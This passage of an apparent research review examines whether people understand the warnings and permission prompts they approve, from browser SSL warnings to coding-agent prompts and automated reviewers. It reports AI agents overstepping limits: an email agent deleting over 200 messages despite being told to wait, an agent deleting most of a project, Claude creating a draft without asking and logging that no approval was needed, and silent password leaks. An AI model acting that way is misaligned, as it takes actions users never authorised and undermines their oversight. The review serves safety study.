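The harness can give dangerous actions their own look only if it can recognise them. It may recognise a command that deletes a folder, but it would miss the danger in `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine. Changing the appearance of every prompt doesn't require the harness to judge the action, but it draws just as much attention to the many harmless prompts. Three weeks of data on app warnings also can't establish whether the benefit would last through months of daily work.

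Attention also helps less when the text is hard to understand. The app store's risky permissions were in plain English, and the students had passed a quiz on them, so anyone who read the warning could make the right choice. Under those conditions, restoring attention brought back many correct refusals. But users need technical knowledge to judge a shell command, and a more striking dialog can't give them that.

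## Field studies of browser warnings, app permissions and consent dialogs

Outside the laboratory, people see warnings while they are trying to do something else, and nobody has told them which ones to refuse. Firefox and Chrome collect statistics from users who agree to share them, including how often people see a security warning and how often they click through it. These records cover millions of decisions but contain almost no information about people's reasons, so researchers have mostly studied understanding separately, with surveys and interviews.

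### Click-through rates in Firefox and Chrome

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used these records to count how people responded to 25,405,944 warnings in May and June 2013. They studied malware, phishing and SSL warnings, all of which filled the page and could be dismissed by the user. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on Google's list of sites that infect computers or trick people into giving away information such as passwords. An SSL warning, the certificate error that Herley discussed, may appear because someone on the network is intercepting the connection or because the site's owner set up the server badly.

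| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can protect people in practice, contrary to most earlier research. For example, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, showed SSL warnings to 100 people looking up information in a laboratory, and between 55% and 100% clicked through, depending on the warning and the site. When another team repeated the study, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt think the laboratory setting explains part of the difference between the earlier results and their own, and that browser makers had also improved their warnings since the earlier studies.

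The malware and phishing rates are the easiest to interpret. Google's list had so few false alarms that nearly everyone who clicked through was heading for a dangerous site, so these rates are close to an approval rate for harmful proposals. The likelihood ratio also requires an approval rate for harmless proposals, and false alarms were too rare to estimate it. The SSL rates are much harder to interpret. Many SSL warnings come from badly configured servers, and the browser usually can't tell these from attacks, so a click-through rate of 70.2% could reflect carelessness, good judgement or some of each.

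The warnings also had several advantages over an agent's permission prompts. They were rare, they filled the page, and the safe choice was usually just to go somewhere else. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month. A developer may see dozens of permission prompts in a day, and refusing one holds up their own work.

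Technical skill did not clearly make users more likely to heed browser warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 18.2% of malware warnings and 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 7.1% and 8.9% for Windows users. Linux computers attract less malware, which might justify some of the extra confidence, but Linux gives no protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that Linux users were more skilled. Still, many users of coding agents are programmers, and these figures give little reason to expect them to be more cautious than other people.

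### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

Chrome's and Firefox's clickthrough rates for SSL warnings differed by 37 percentage points. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) tested how much of this gap came from the warning's design by showing some Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning. Over ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned users to one of seven versions of the warning, which appeared 130,754 times in total.

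People clicked through 67.9% of the standard Chrome warnings and 56.1% of the copies of Firefox's warning shown in Chrome, so the design accounts for about 12 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers. The real Firefox warning also ended with a pop-up dialog, where about 15% of people turned back. If the dialog had the same effect in Chrome, it would account for another 8 points, and design would explain between a third and a half of the gap.

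Most of the individual features the researchers tested made little difference. A drawing of a policeman staring at the user did not reduce click-through, and a drawing of a criminal reduced it by 1.4 percentage points. Users had to click twice to get past the Firefox copy, but 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. The researchers suspect that the wording, layout or choice of default button made the Firefox warning more effective, but they did not test these separately.

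Part of the remaining gap may come from how the browsers counted decisions. When someone clicked through an SSL warning in Firefox, the browser by default stopped warning them about that site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one site with a warning and visits another nine times. The same behaviour produces a 50% click-through rate in Firefox and a 90% rate in Chrome.

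Coding agents that offer "don't ask again" create the same problem for anyone reading their logs. Once a developer permanently allows a routine command, it no longer triggers a prompt. The approval rate for the remaining prompts may then fall, making the developer seem more careful even though they review commands the same way as before.

Chrome also blocked people from clicking through SSL warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the study excluded those warnings. Firefox users saw more dismissible warnings on such sites, where they may have been more cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the gap, but only if Chrome users would have obeyed every excluded warning.

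### Trust in familiar sites

People's history with a site also affects how they respond to warnings, although researchers measured this for malware warnings and not for the SSL gap. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, analysed 3,875,758 malware warnings that Chrome displayed over four weeks in early 2014. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites they had not.

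The researchers then asked 1,397 people online how they would respond to warnings about YouTube or an unknown blog. People said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realise that attackers can break into a reputable site and spread malware through it. Someone who clicks through for this reason has read and considered the warning but misunderstood the danger. Users could make a similar mistake by trusting an agent that has worked well for months when it has read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions.

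Familiarity can't explain all of the variation in click-through. The rate for previously visited sites ranged from 15.6% to 54.3% on different days, while the rate for new sites stayed between 9.3% and 17.2%. News reports may be one reason for the daily changes. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network triggered malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News, and several news outlets advised people to obey them. Click-through fell from 15% to 8%, even though the affected sites were some of the best known on the web. People also chose which sites to visit, so some of the difference between familiar and new sites may come from how much they wanted to reach the sites they already used.

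### What the time before a click adds

Chrome also recorded how long people spent on SSL warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of the people who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. They infer that people who click through have often given the warning less thought.

At that speed, few people can have read the whole warning. The main text of one version from the following year was 70 words long, which takes most adults more than ten seconds to read. A quick click shows that the person didn't read the text on this occasion, but they may have known what it said from an earlier visit, especially since Chrome repeated the warning every time.

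People were also quickest to click through the most common SSL error, an untrusted issuer, which means that the browser did not recognise the organisation that had vouched for the site. About half of these warnings led to a click-through within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. People clicked through 81.8% of untrusted-issuer warnings and 57.4% of expired-certificate warnings.

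Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, which fits the laboratory evidence that attention falls with repetition. They reject the alternative explanation, that untrusted-issuer errors tend to appear on less important sites, because the type of error made little difference to how many Firefox users confirmed their decision in the final pop-up. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Firefox recorded the error type only after someone had chosen to add an exception. The sample therefore excluded anyone who had turned back earlier because of how important the site seemed.

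Optional choices are better evidence of attention than a click on "confirm", which people can make without noticing any detail of the dialog. The Firefox pop-up had a pre-ticked box that would save the exception permanently, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time. A person who unticks the box has noticed at least one detail and acted on it, but may not have understood the certificate error.

### What people thought the warnings meant

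Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people, and according to Felt and colleagues (2015), fewer than half could accurately explain an SSL warning in their own words. Some thought the warning was about viruses. One person believed it was harmless on a Mac. Using a Mac might protect against some malware, but it does not protect a connection that someone is intercepting.

Other mistakes were more subtle. In interviews by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which the same paper reviews, six people without technical expertise said they could ignore SSL warnings on bank websites because banks have good security. But a warning on a bank's website is more likely to indicate an attack than one on a small site, because a bank is less likely to have a badly configured server. These people could explain their reasoning, but it would have led them to ignore the warnings that mattered most.

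Felt, Ha and colleagues found similar results for phone permissions in *Android Permissions* (2012). At the time, Android listed everything an app wanted to access just before the user installed it, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online, then interviewed another 25 in a laboratory and watched them find and install an app on their own phones.

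In both studies, 17% of people paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that permissions existed, even though Android had displayed them before every installation. A log would have recorded that these people accepted the permissions each time.

To test comprehension, the survey showed respondents three permissions from a set of 11 and asked what each would allow an app to do. Only 3% answered all three correctly. This was a demanding standard, since some questions tested fine distinctions, such as whether an app that can read calendar entries can also change them. Comprehension was better in the laboratory interviews, where 24% of participants showed a competent but imperfect understanding. That percentage is only a rough guide because the sample was small and came from the San Francisco area.

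The researchers also got one of the questions wrong at first. They believed that the camera permission controlled only the taking of new pictures and videos, but later discovered that any app could view or edit the phone's photo library without permission, so they had to change the correct answer. If specialists struggled to work out what an app could do after installation, an ordinary user had little chance of learning it from a one-line description. The `setup.py` prompt has the same weakness.

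The study also shows why relying on people's own accounts of whether they read what they approve is risky. Most survey respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions at least once. When interviewers asked laboratory participants for details, only 20% could describe a specific occasion. The survey and laboratory groups were different people, but the gap suggests that some survey respondents overstated how careful they were.

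The 17% and 3% figures come from an old version of Android. They show how badly one form of approval worked and are not estimates for phones today. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to request the most sensitive permissions while running, and users can refuse one and still keep the app. A request for the camera can now appear just after someone presses a button to take a picture, which makes its purpose easier to understand. A plan approval that asks a user to accept a long list of steps together is closer to the old design.

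### Safer behaviour without better understanding

Google's redesign of the Chrome SSL warning is the clearest evidence that people can obey a warning without understanding it. Felt and colleagues (2015) wanted users to understand the warning or, failing that, to obey it. They wrote a shorter, plainer text without technical terms. They also made the safe choice more prominent, with a bright blue button for leaving the site, and hid the link for continuing until the user clicked "Advanced".

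They tested understanding with 7,537 answers to short online surveys. Each survey displayed the text of one of five warnings in the same neutral layout and asked one of these questions:

- **Where the threat comes from:** People had to say whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49.2% chose the correct answer (the hacker), up from 37.7% with the old Chrome text. With only two options, random guessing would have scored 50%.
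- **What data is at risk:** For a warning on a bank's website, only 18% of those who saw the new text correctly chose bank statements. Another 65% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.
- **When the warning is likely to be a false alarm:** People rated an attack as more likely during online banking than while watching movies, which was correct. They did so with all five texts, so the new one brought no improvement.

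The researchers then tested behaviour in a field experiment with users of pre-release versions of Chrome. One version of the warning combined the new text with the old appearance, so they could separate the effects of the two changes.

| Text | Appearance | Warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

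The new text improved understanding of the threat by 11.5 points but raised obedience by only 1.2 points. If each warning counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the change in obedience runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 points, so the text may have had no effect on behaviour. Changing the warning's appearance while keeping the same text raised obedience by another 26.2 points.

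Google released the grey version of the warning in Chrome 37 in August 2014. Among ordinary users who shared their statistics, obedience to the warning rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. The 70.2% click-through rate from 2013 is therefore out of date. The improvement lasted, so novelty probably doesn't explain it, although people who see one warning a month or less would take a long time to get used to a new design.

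The people who answered the experiment's surveys were not the people whose clicks Chrome recorded, and the surveys left out the new page design. As a result, nobody measured what users understood after seeing the finished warning. It seems unlikely, though, that they learned from a blue button where the threat came from or which data was at risk.

The improvement also doesn't show that people became better at recognising attacks. Chrome could not distinguish real warnings from false ones, so the higher refusal rate may include many refusals of harmless sites. Suppose people had clicked through 69% of both real and false warnings before the redesign, and 42% of both afterwards. Many more people would be safe from attack, but the likelihood ratio of a click-through would be 1 both before and after. In signal detection theory, this would be a change in criterion, with sensitivity remaining at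 zero.

Some of those refusals might not have been decisions. The researchers worried that users might overlook the "Advanced" link and think they had no way to continue. They found no such complaints in Chrome's help centre, but people who gave up or switched browsers may never have complained.

The designer of a permission prompt could use the same techniques to make developers refuse more commands, which might be worthwhile if the commands are dangerous. But neither a higher refusal rate nor a high approval rate would prove that the developers understood the commands.

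### Consent dialogs and the pull towards "accept"

Browser makers design warnings to turn people back from dangerous sites, while website operators usually design consent dialogs to push people toward sharing personal data. An agent's permission prompt resembles a consent dialog in this respect, because the work continues only if the user says yes.

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool to see what makes people agree. The versions differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. People agreed less often when the request was polite or when the buttons made it clear that the choice was voluntary, although earlier work in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase consent.

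The researchers think people had learned to accept software licence agreements, the long legal texts that users must agree to before installing a program. The more the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. The researchers used response times to help distinguish automatic answers from considered ones. Polite wording may have made people slightly more likely to accept, but it also made the dialog look less like the ones they accepted automatically, and this had a larger effect.

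This is field evidence for the carry-over that Vance and colleagues later studied in experiments. The participants used a privacy tool, so they probably cared more than most people about their data, yet the dialog's appearance still influenced them. Response times don't measure what they understood, though, and someone who accepts quickly may not mind the terms.

Research on privacy policies suggests that many people don't know what they have accepted. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes a study by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which 74% of people skipped the privacy policy and 97% agreed to it. Many failed to notice harmful terms in a policy. This failure is stronger evidence than the acceptance rate alone, because a careful reader should have rejected those terms.

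More recent field experiments have looked at cookie notices, which ask people to let a website store data that can track them. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. People were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left of the screen than elsewhere. They were also more willing to accept tracking when the notice offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each use of cookies separately. A single yes may therefore cover uses that a person would have refused if asked about each one. The same risk arises when an agent asks for approval of a whole plan.

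Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, tested cookie notices across many websites, using a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the notices participants saw during ordinary browsing. Even when the design did not push them towards an answer, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Of the manipulative designs, hiding the other options behind an extra click increased acceptance the most. Because the extension chose the design at random, the extra acceptances must have come from the layout and not from different views about privacy. The results come from a preliminary draft, and people who agree to install a research extension may be unusually willing to share data.

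The effect of an extra click may depend on when it comes. In the Chrome experiment with the copied Firefox warning, 98% of people who made the first click also made the second, because they had already decided to continue. The extra click had a large effect in cookie notices with hidden options, where someone who hasn't decided yet sees "accept" as the easy answer and may never look for another. Chrome's 2014 redesign used the same technique to encourage the safer choice, by hiding the link for continuing to the site.

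Few people see information that is hidden behind a click. In Akhawe and Felt's study, people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. If a permission prompt displayed a short summary and put the full command behind a "details" button, most users would probably approve the summary without seeing the command.

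## Logs, incident reports and interviews from people who use software agents

Companies that make coding agents can count how users answer permission prompts, much as browser makers did with security warnings. The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Five months later, it reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

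Refusals fell from about 7 in every 100 prompts to 3. Users may have become less careful, or the proposals may have improved. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed, since some users had moved to automated review in the meantime. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts or the period they cover, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. In another engineering post, it says that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says the same, and adds that the problem gets worse when engineers supervise several agents at once. This fits the laboratory evidence on repeated warnings. But both companies were promoting features that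 reduce the number of prompts.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they probably don't just agree to whatever the software proposes. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan is mostly in ordinary language, it arrives before the work starts, and the user can compare it with what they just asked for.

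Plans may also be wrong more often, because each one contains many decisions. Suppose a user would object to 3% of an agent's steps, whether they saw them one at a time or in a list. If the objections were independent, a plan with 16 steps would contain at least one objectionable step about 39% of the time. Both of Anthropic's figures could then arise even if users scrutinized every step equally. This is a simplification, since the steps in real plans are broader than single commands and one bad assumption can spoil several of them, but it shows that users might need to give plans little extra scrutiny to produce the difference between the figures.

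People may also reject a plan for different reasons than they refuse a command. Someone who wants a different testing tool in step four may reject a harmless plan just to get it revised. Rejecting a plan before work begins is also less disruptive than refusing a command in the middle of a task. And people who switch on plan mode have chosen to review a plan, while some people who see permission prompts would prefer not to. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a later command for others.

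### Standing rules and sessions without prompts

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic's August post, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command that starts a script interpreter such as Python, which the company considers essentially equivalent.

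It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly half of active users had given the agent permission to run almost anything, and in the second, about a quarter had. Either share is large for such a broad permission.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who removed every check with people who may have exempted one harmless command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, which is a clearer sign of users skipping checks.

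The 97% approval rate excludes sessions with prompts turned off and commands that a rule already allows. If the least careful users turn prompts off, the people still answering them are more careful than average. But some experts may turn prompts off because they work in an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage.

People also seem to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom without stepping in much more often. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but it also warns, in text The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may only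 have been changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had.

Some people who build these systems set similar rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its checks switched off. Unfamiliarity with the technology seems an unlikely explanation, since these users work at an AI company. The researchers blame frustration with prompts that interrupt long tasks, though they don't report asking the users.

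A person can create a broad permission without meaning to. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user objected to a pre-ticked box on the approval prompt. Clicking "Run" with the box ticked approved the command and also switched the user's general setting to automated review. Someone replying in the thread conceded that the design wasn't clear enough about consent. This is one complaint, but someone reading a log of that click could conclude that the user changed the setting deliberately, when the user only wanted to run a command.

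### High approval rates from automated reviewers

The OpenAI figures most comparable to Anthropic's come from automated rather than human review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this review with 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

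This reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, yet it can tell many harmful actions from harmless ones. It denied 90.3% of synthetic test cases of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond the task it was given. If nearly all the real requests were harmless, the reviewer was about 10 times as likely to approve a harmless request as one of these overreach cases.

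Anthropic's automated reviewer performed similarly in March 2026. It allowed 99.6% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, so it was about six times as likely to allow an ordinary action as an overreaching one. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

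A 97% approval rate would therefore not reflect badly on human reviewers if they too refused most harmful proposals. Claude Code's published figures don't show whether they did, and Anthropic investigated this separately in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

Approval rates also depend on which actions reach the reviewer. Cursor says its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, about four times the rate at OpenAI. The higher rate doesn't show that Cursor's reviewer is stricter, because Cursor handles many commands with rules or a sandbox before the reviewer sees them, and the remaining actions may be riskier.

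In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, its reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the code on the server. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. An approval given with little thought can therefore help let through a later action that the user never sees.

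### Serious harm in manually approved sessions

Anthropic has also compared sessions with manual approval to sessions with automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a live production database.

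Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, and presents this as evidence that automated review is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts.

One weakness of the comparison is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and six in each group contained serious harm. Suppose also that the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, even though it was equally common in both groups overall. Anthropic doesn't report how often the safety systems flagged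 each kind of session.

Users also chose their own mode, because automated review was not yet the default. In March, Anthropic had warned that automated review was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which gave users a reason to choose manual approval for dangerous work. If people followed this advice, manual sessions would include more work on production systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people chose automated review for long, ambitious tasks.

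A third problem is that in a session with manual approval, a harmful command may have run without a prompt under one of the broad standing rules that automated review sets aside. Anthropic doesn't separate the harmful actions that a person approved from those that a rule allowed, so the 6.3% doesn't show how often people approved harmful actions by mistake.

The grading is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say how often people checked the model's grades or agreed with them. It gives neither the number of sessions nor a margin of error. It also sells the product and published the figures to explain why it was changing the default. The figures could still be right, but they are weak evidence about how much safer one mode is. They more firmly support the conclusion that serious, unrequested harm occurred in some real sessions even with manual approval switched on.

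### What public reports of file damage add

Incident reports describe individual failures in more detail than logs do. Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Most (205) are from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest are from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They left out cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

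They found that user review was a cause in 105 reports, the model in 168 and the harness in 218. Many reports had more than one cause. Of the 105, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had set the agent to run without asking, and 31 involved uninformative prompts, such as the one for the `setup.py` command. Some reports fell into both groups.

In most of the reports where Zhong and colleagues list review as a cause, nobody reviewed the action, so these reports provide little evidence about how well people understand the prompts they answer. The other 31 are more relevant, because in them people approved commands whose effects they could not have worked out from the screen.

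A Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The permission was sensible for the original job, which the user presumably understood well enough. But they had not considered, or had forgotten, that it would also apply to whatever the agent did next.

The researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything. This agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own users, but public reports can't establish how common the behaviour is. People seldom write a report when they read a prompt and refuse a harmful command, or when they approve without looking and nothing goes wrong. We therefore can't estimate from these reports how likely an unread approval is to cause damage. People who post complaints about a product may also leave out that they clicked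 "yes".

The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output while refining the definitions. The labels required judgement, so the exact counts could change with different definitions, although the large gap between 80 and 31 would probably remain.

The reports also offer some evidence on whether people learn from bad approvals. Where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed the damage immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware, usually because the agent had silently leaked a password or key. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since users can't report what they haven't noticed. A developer who approves a leak may see no problem and conclude that approving was safe.

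### An instruction to confirm that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

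The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that her real inbox was too large for the safeguards she had used in the trial, and mentions "compaction effects". When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness shortens the earlier parts, and an instruction can be lost. Zhong and colleagues found the same fault in 28 of their reports. In 38 reports, including some of the same ones, the agent still had the instruction but ignored it.

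Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The press accounts rely on her posts on X, including her technical explanation, but the basic lesson doesn't depend on the details. She had asked the model to confirm before acting, but nothing outside the model held the deletions back until she answered, so there was no confirmation step in the sense used here. If she had clicked to approve the deletions, investigators could have asked what she understood, but she never approved anything.

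A setting in the product is usually stronger than an instruction in the conversation, but it can also fail. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set Claude to ask before creating an email draft. Claude created one without asking, and its log recorded that no approval was required. The researchers repeated the test in a fresh session to confirm the result. They also found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, kept permission to delete files in an old task after the user had started a new one, contrary to its warning. A draft does little harm, but anyone using a log as evidence of human approval should first check that the approval settings work.

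### What practitioners say they understand

*Let the Agent Do It?* used interviews and a survey to study what people were thinking, which logs can't show. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns they had found. Of those 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

Almost half of the interviewees said they understood what agents do only partly or not at all. Survey respondents were more confident, with 73.0% claiming full understanding and 24.3% partial understanding. Yet 62.6% of the same respondents said they doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 reported both full understanding and doubts. Someone may understand how an agent works and still distrust its reports of what it is doing, so the two answers are compatible, but the overlap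 suggests that "full understanding" meant something limited.

In the interviews, practitioners were most confident about what they could see, such as changed lines and output, and less sure how the agent chose its actions or used their data. They built much of this understanding by checking the work during or after a task. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they checked its logs or the reasoning it displayed. A developer may therefore understand an action quite well afterwards without having understood it when they approved it. One interviewee said the agent had done something different from what they expected when they approved the action.

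When deciding whether to give permission, people relied on a few recognisable features of the request:

| Response to a type of permission request | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant access with a clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant access if they trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
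| Less likely to let the agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to approve an action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant administrator ("root") access | 56.1% |

These are mostly sensible rules, and the one about fitting the task requires users to compare the action with their request. But users can apply several of them without understanding the particular command. The rules can also mislead. An agent with read-only access can still leak a password it reads, and leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. Trust in a vendor is not evidence that a script somebody else wrote is safe.

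Of the people asked, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee questioned an agent that asked to delete an entire drive. Checking such requests more carefully should catch obvious dangers, but not those in a routine command like `python3 setup.py`.

Familiarity, time pressure and the number of requests made people less careful. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found the permission messages easy to understand but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones. Another said that with a delivery due in three hours, they would read nothing and only test whether the result worked. In these cases, people might have passed a comprehension test on the actions they approved without reading.

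*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Otherwise, a system that learns from past clicks when to stop asking for confirmation could stop because a developer approved actions out of fatigue.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while using Codex to find a bug. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. They may have objected to the whole original approach, but the software recorded only that they had refused particular commands.

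### The limits of self-report

Respondents' accounts of their own attention varied with the question. When asked how they handled permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Some people may pay close attention to the settings and skim the prompts, but 70.1% is a poor estimate of how many read what they approve.

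Participants did not have to explain a real command or predict its effects, so the 73.0% measures their confidence, not their comprehension. The researchers note that people tend to overrate their understanding. Like the Android survey, the study relied on what participants remembered. The researchers did not watch participants work or examine their logs.

The sample also makes the percentages less reliable. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities, and people with strong views about agents may have been more willing to take part. Survey respondents also chose from lists of answers based on the interviews, which may have reminded them of precautions they seldom take. The study is better evidence of why people approve actions than of how often each reason applies. To find that out, researchers would need to record a developer's approvals,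 ask the developer soon after each click what the action was going to do, and check the answers against what it did.

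## Experiments in which people are asked to approve a harmful action

Researchers can plant harmful or unrequested actions among ordinary ones to test whether people read what they approve, which can't be determined from logs alone. Suppose two developers each approve 97 of 100 routine prompts. One reads every command, while the other presses Enter without reading and occasionally hits the wrong key. Their logs look the same, but if the agent proposes uploading their passwords, only the first developer is likely to refuse.

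The idea of planting targets is older than software agents. Researchers who study medical and baggage screening call the planted cases catch trials or probe trials, and have tried using them to keep screeners alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Any effect on alertness is a problem for a researcher who only wants to measure attention, because people who expect planted actions may read more carefully than usual.

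### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers it had hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

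143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

Since 86.4% of testers approved the dangerous command, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have been only 1.16 even if they had approved every harmless one. An approval from one of these testers was therefore almost no evidence that a command was safe.

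The experiment provides less evidence about why the testers approved, because nobody asked them what the command would do. Some may not have read it, and others may have read it without seeing the danger. Others may have seen the danger and not minded, since they were working on a disposable disk with none of their own code or files at stake. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual, so it is unclear whether developers on real projects would do better or worse.

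Each tester received only one planted command, so the experiment can't show how refusals would be spread across people. One tester in seven might read every prompt, or every tester might read one prompt in seven. In the first case, a manager could find the careful testers and give them the risky work, but this wouldn't help in the second. Planting several commands per person would distinguish between the two, although testers might then start to look for them.

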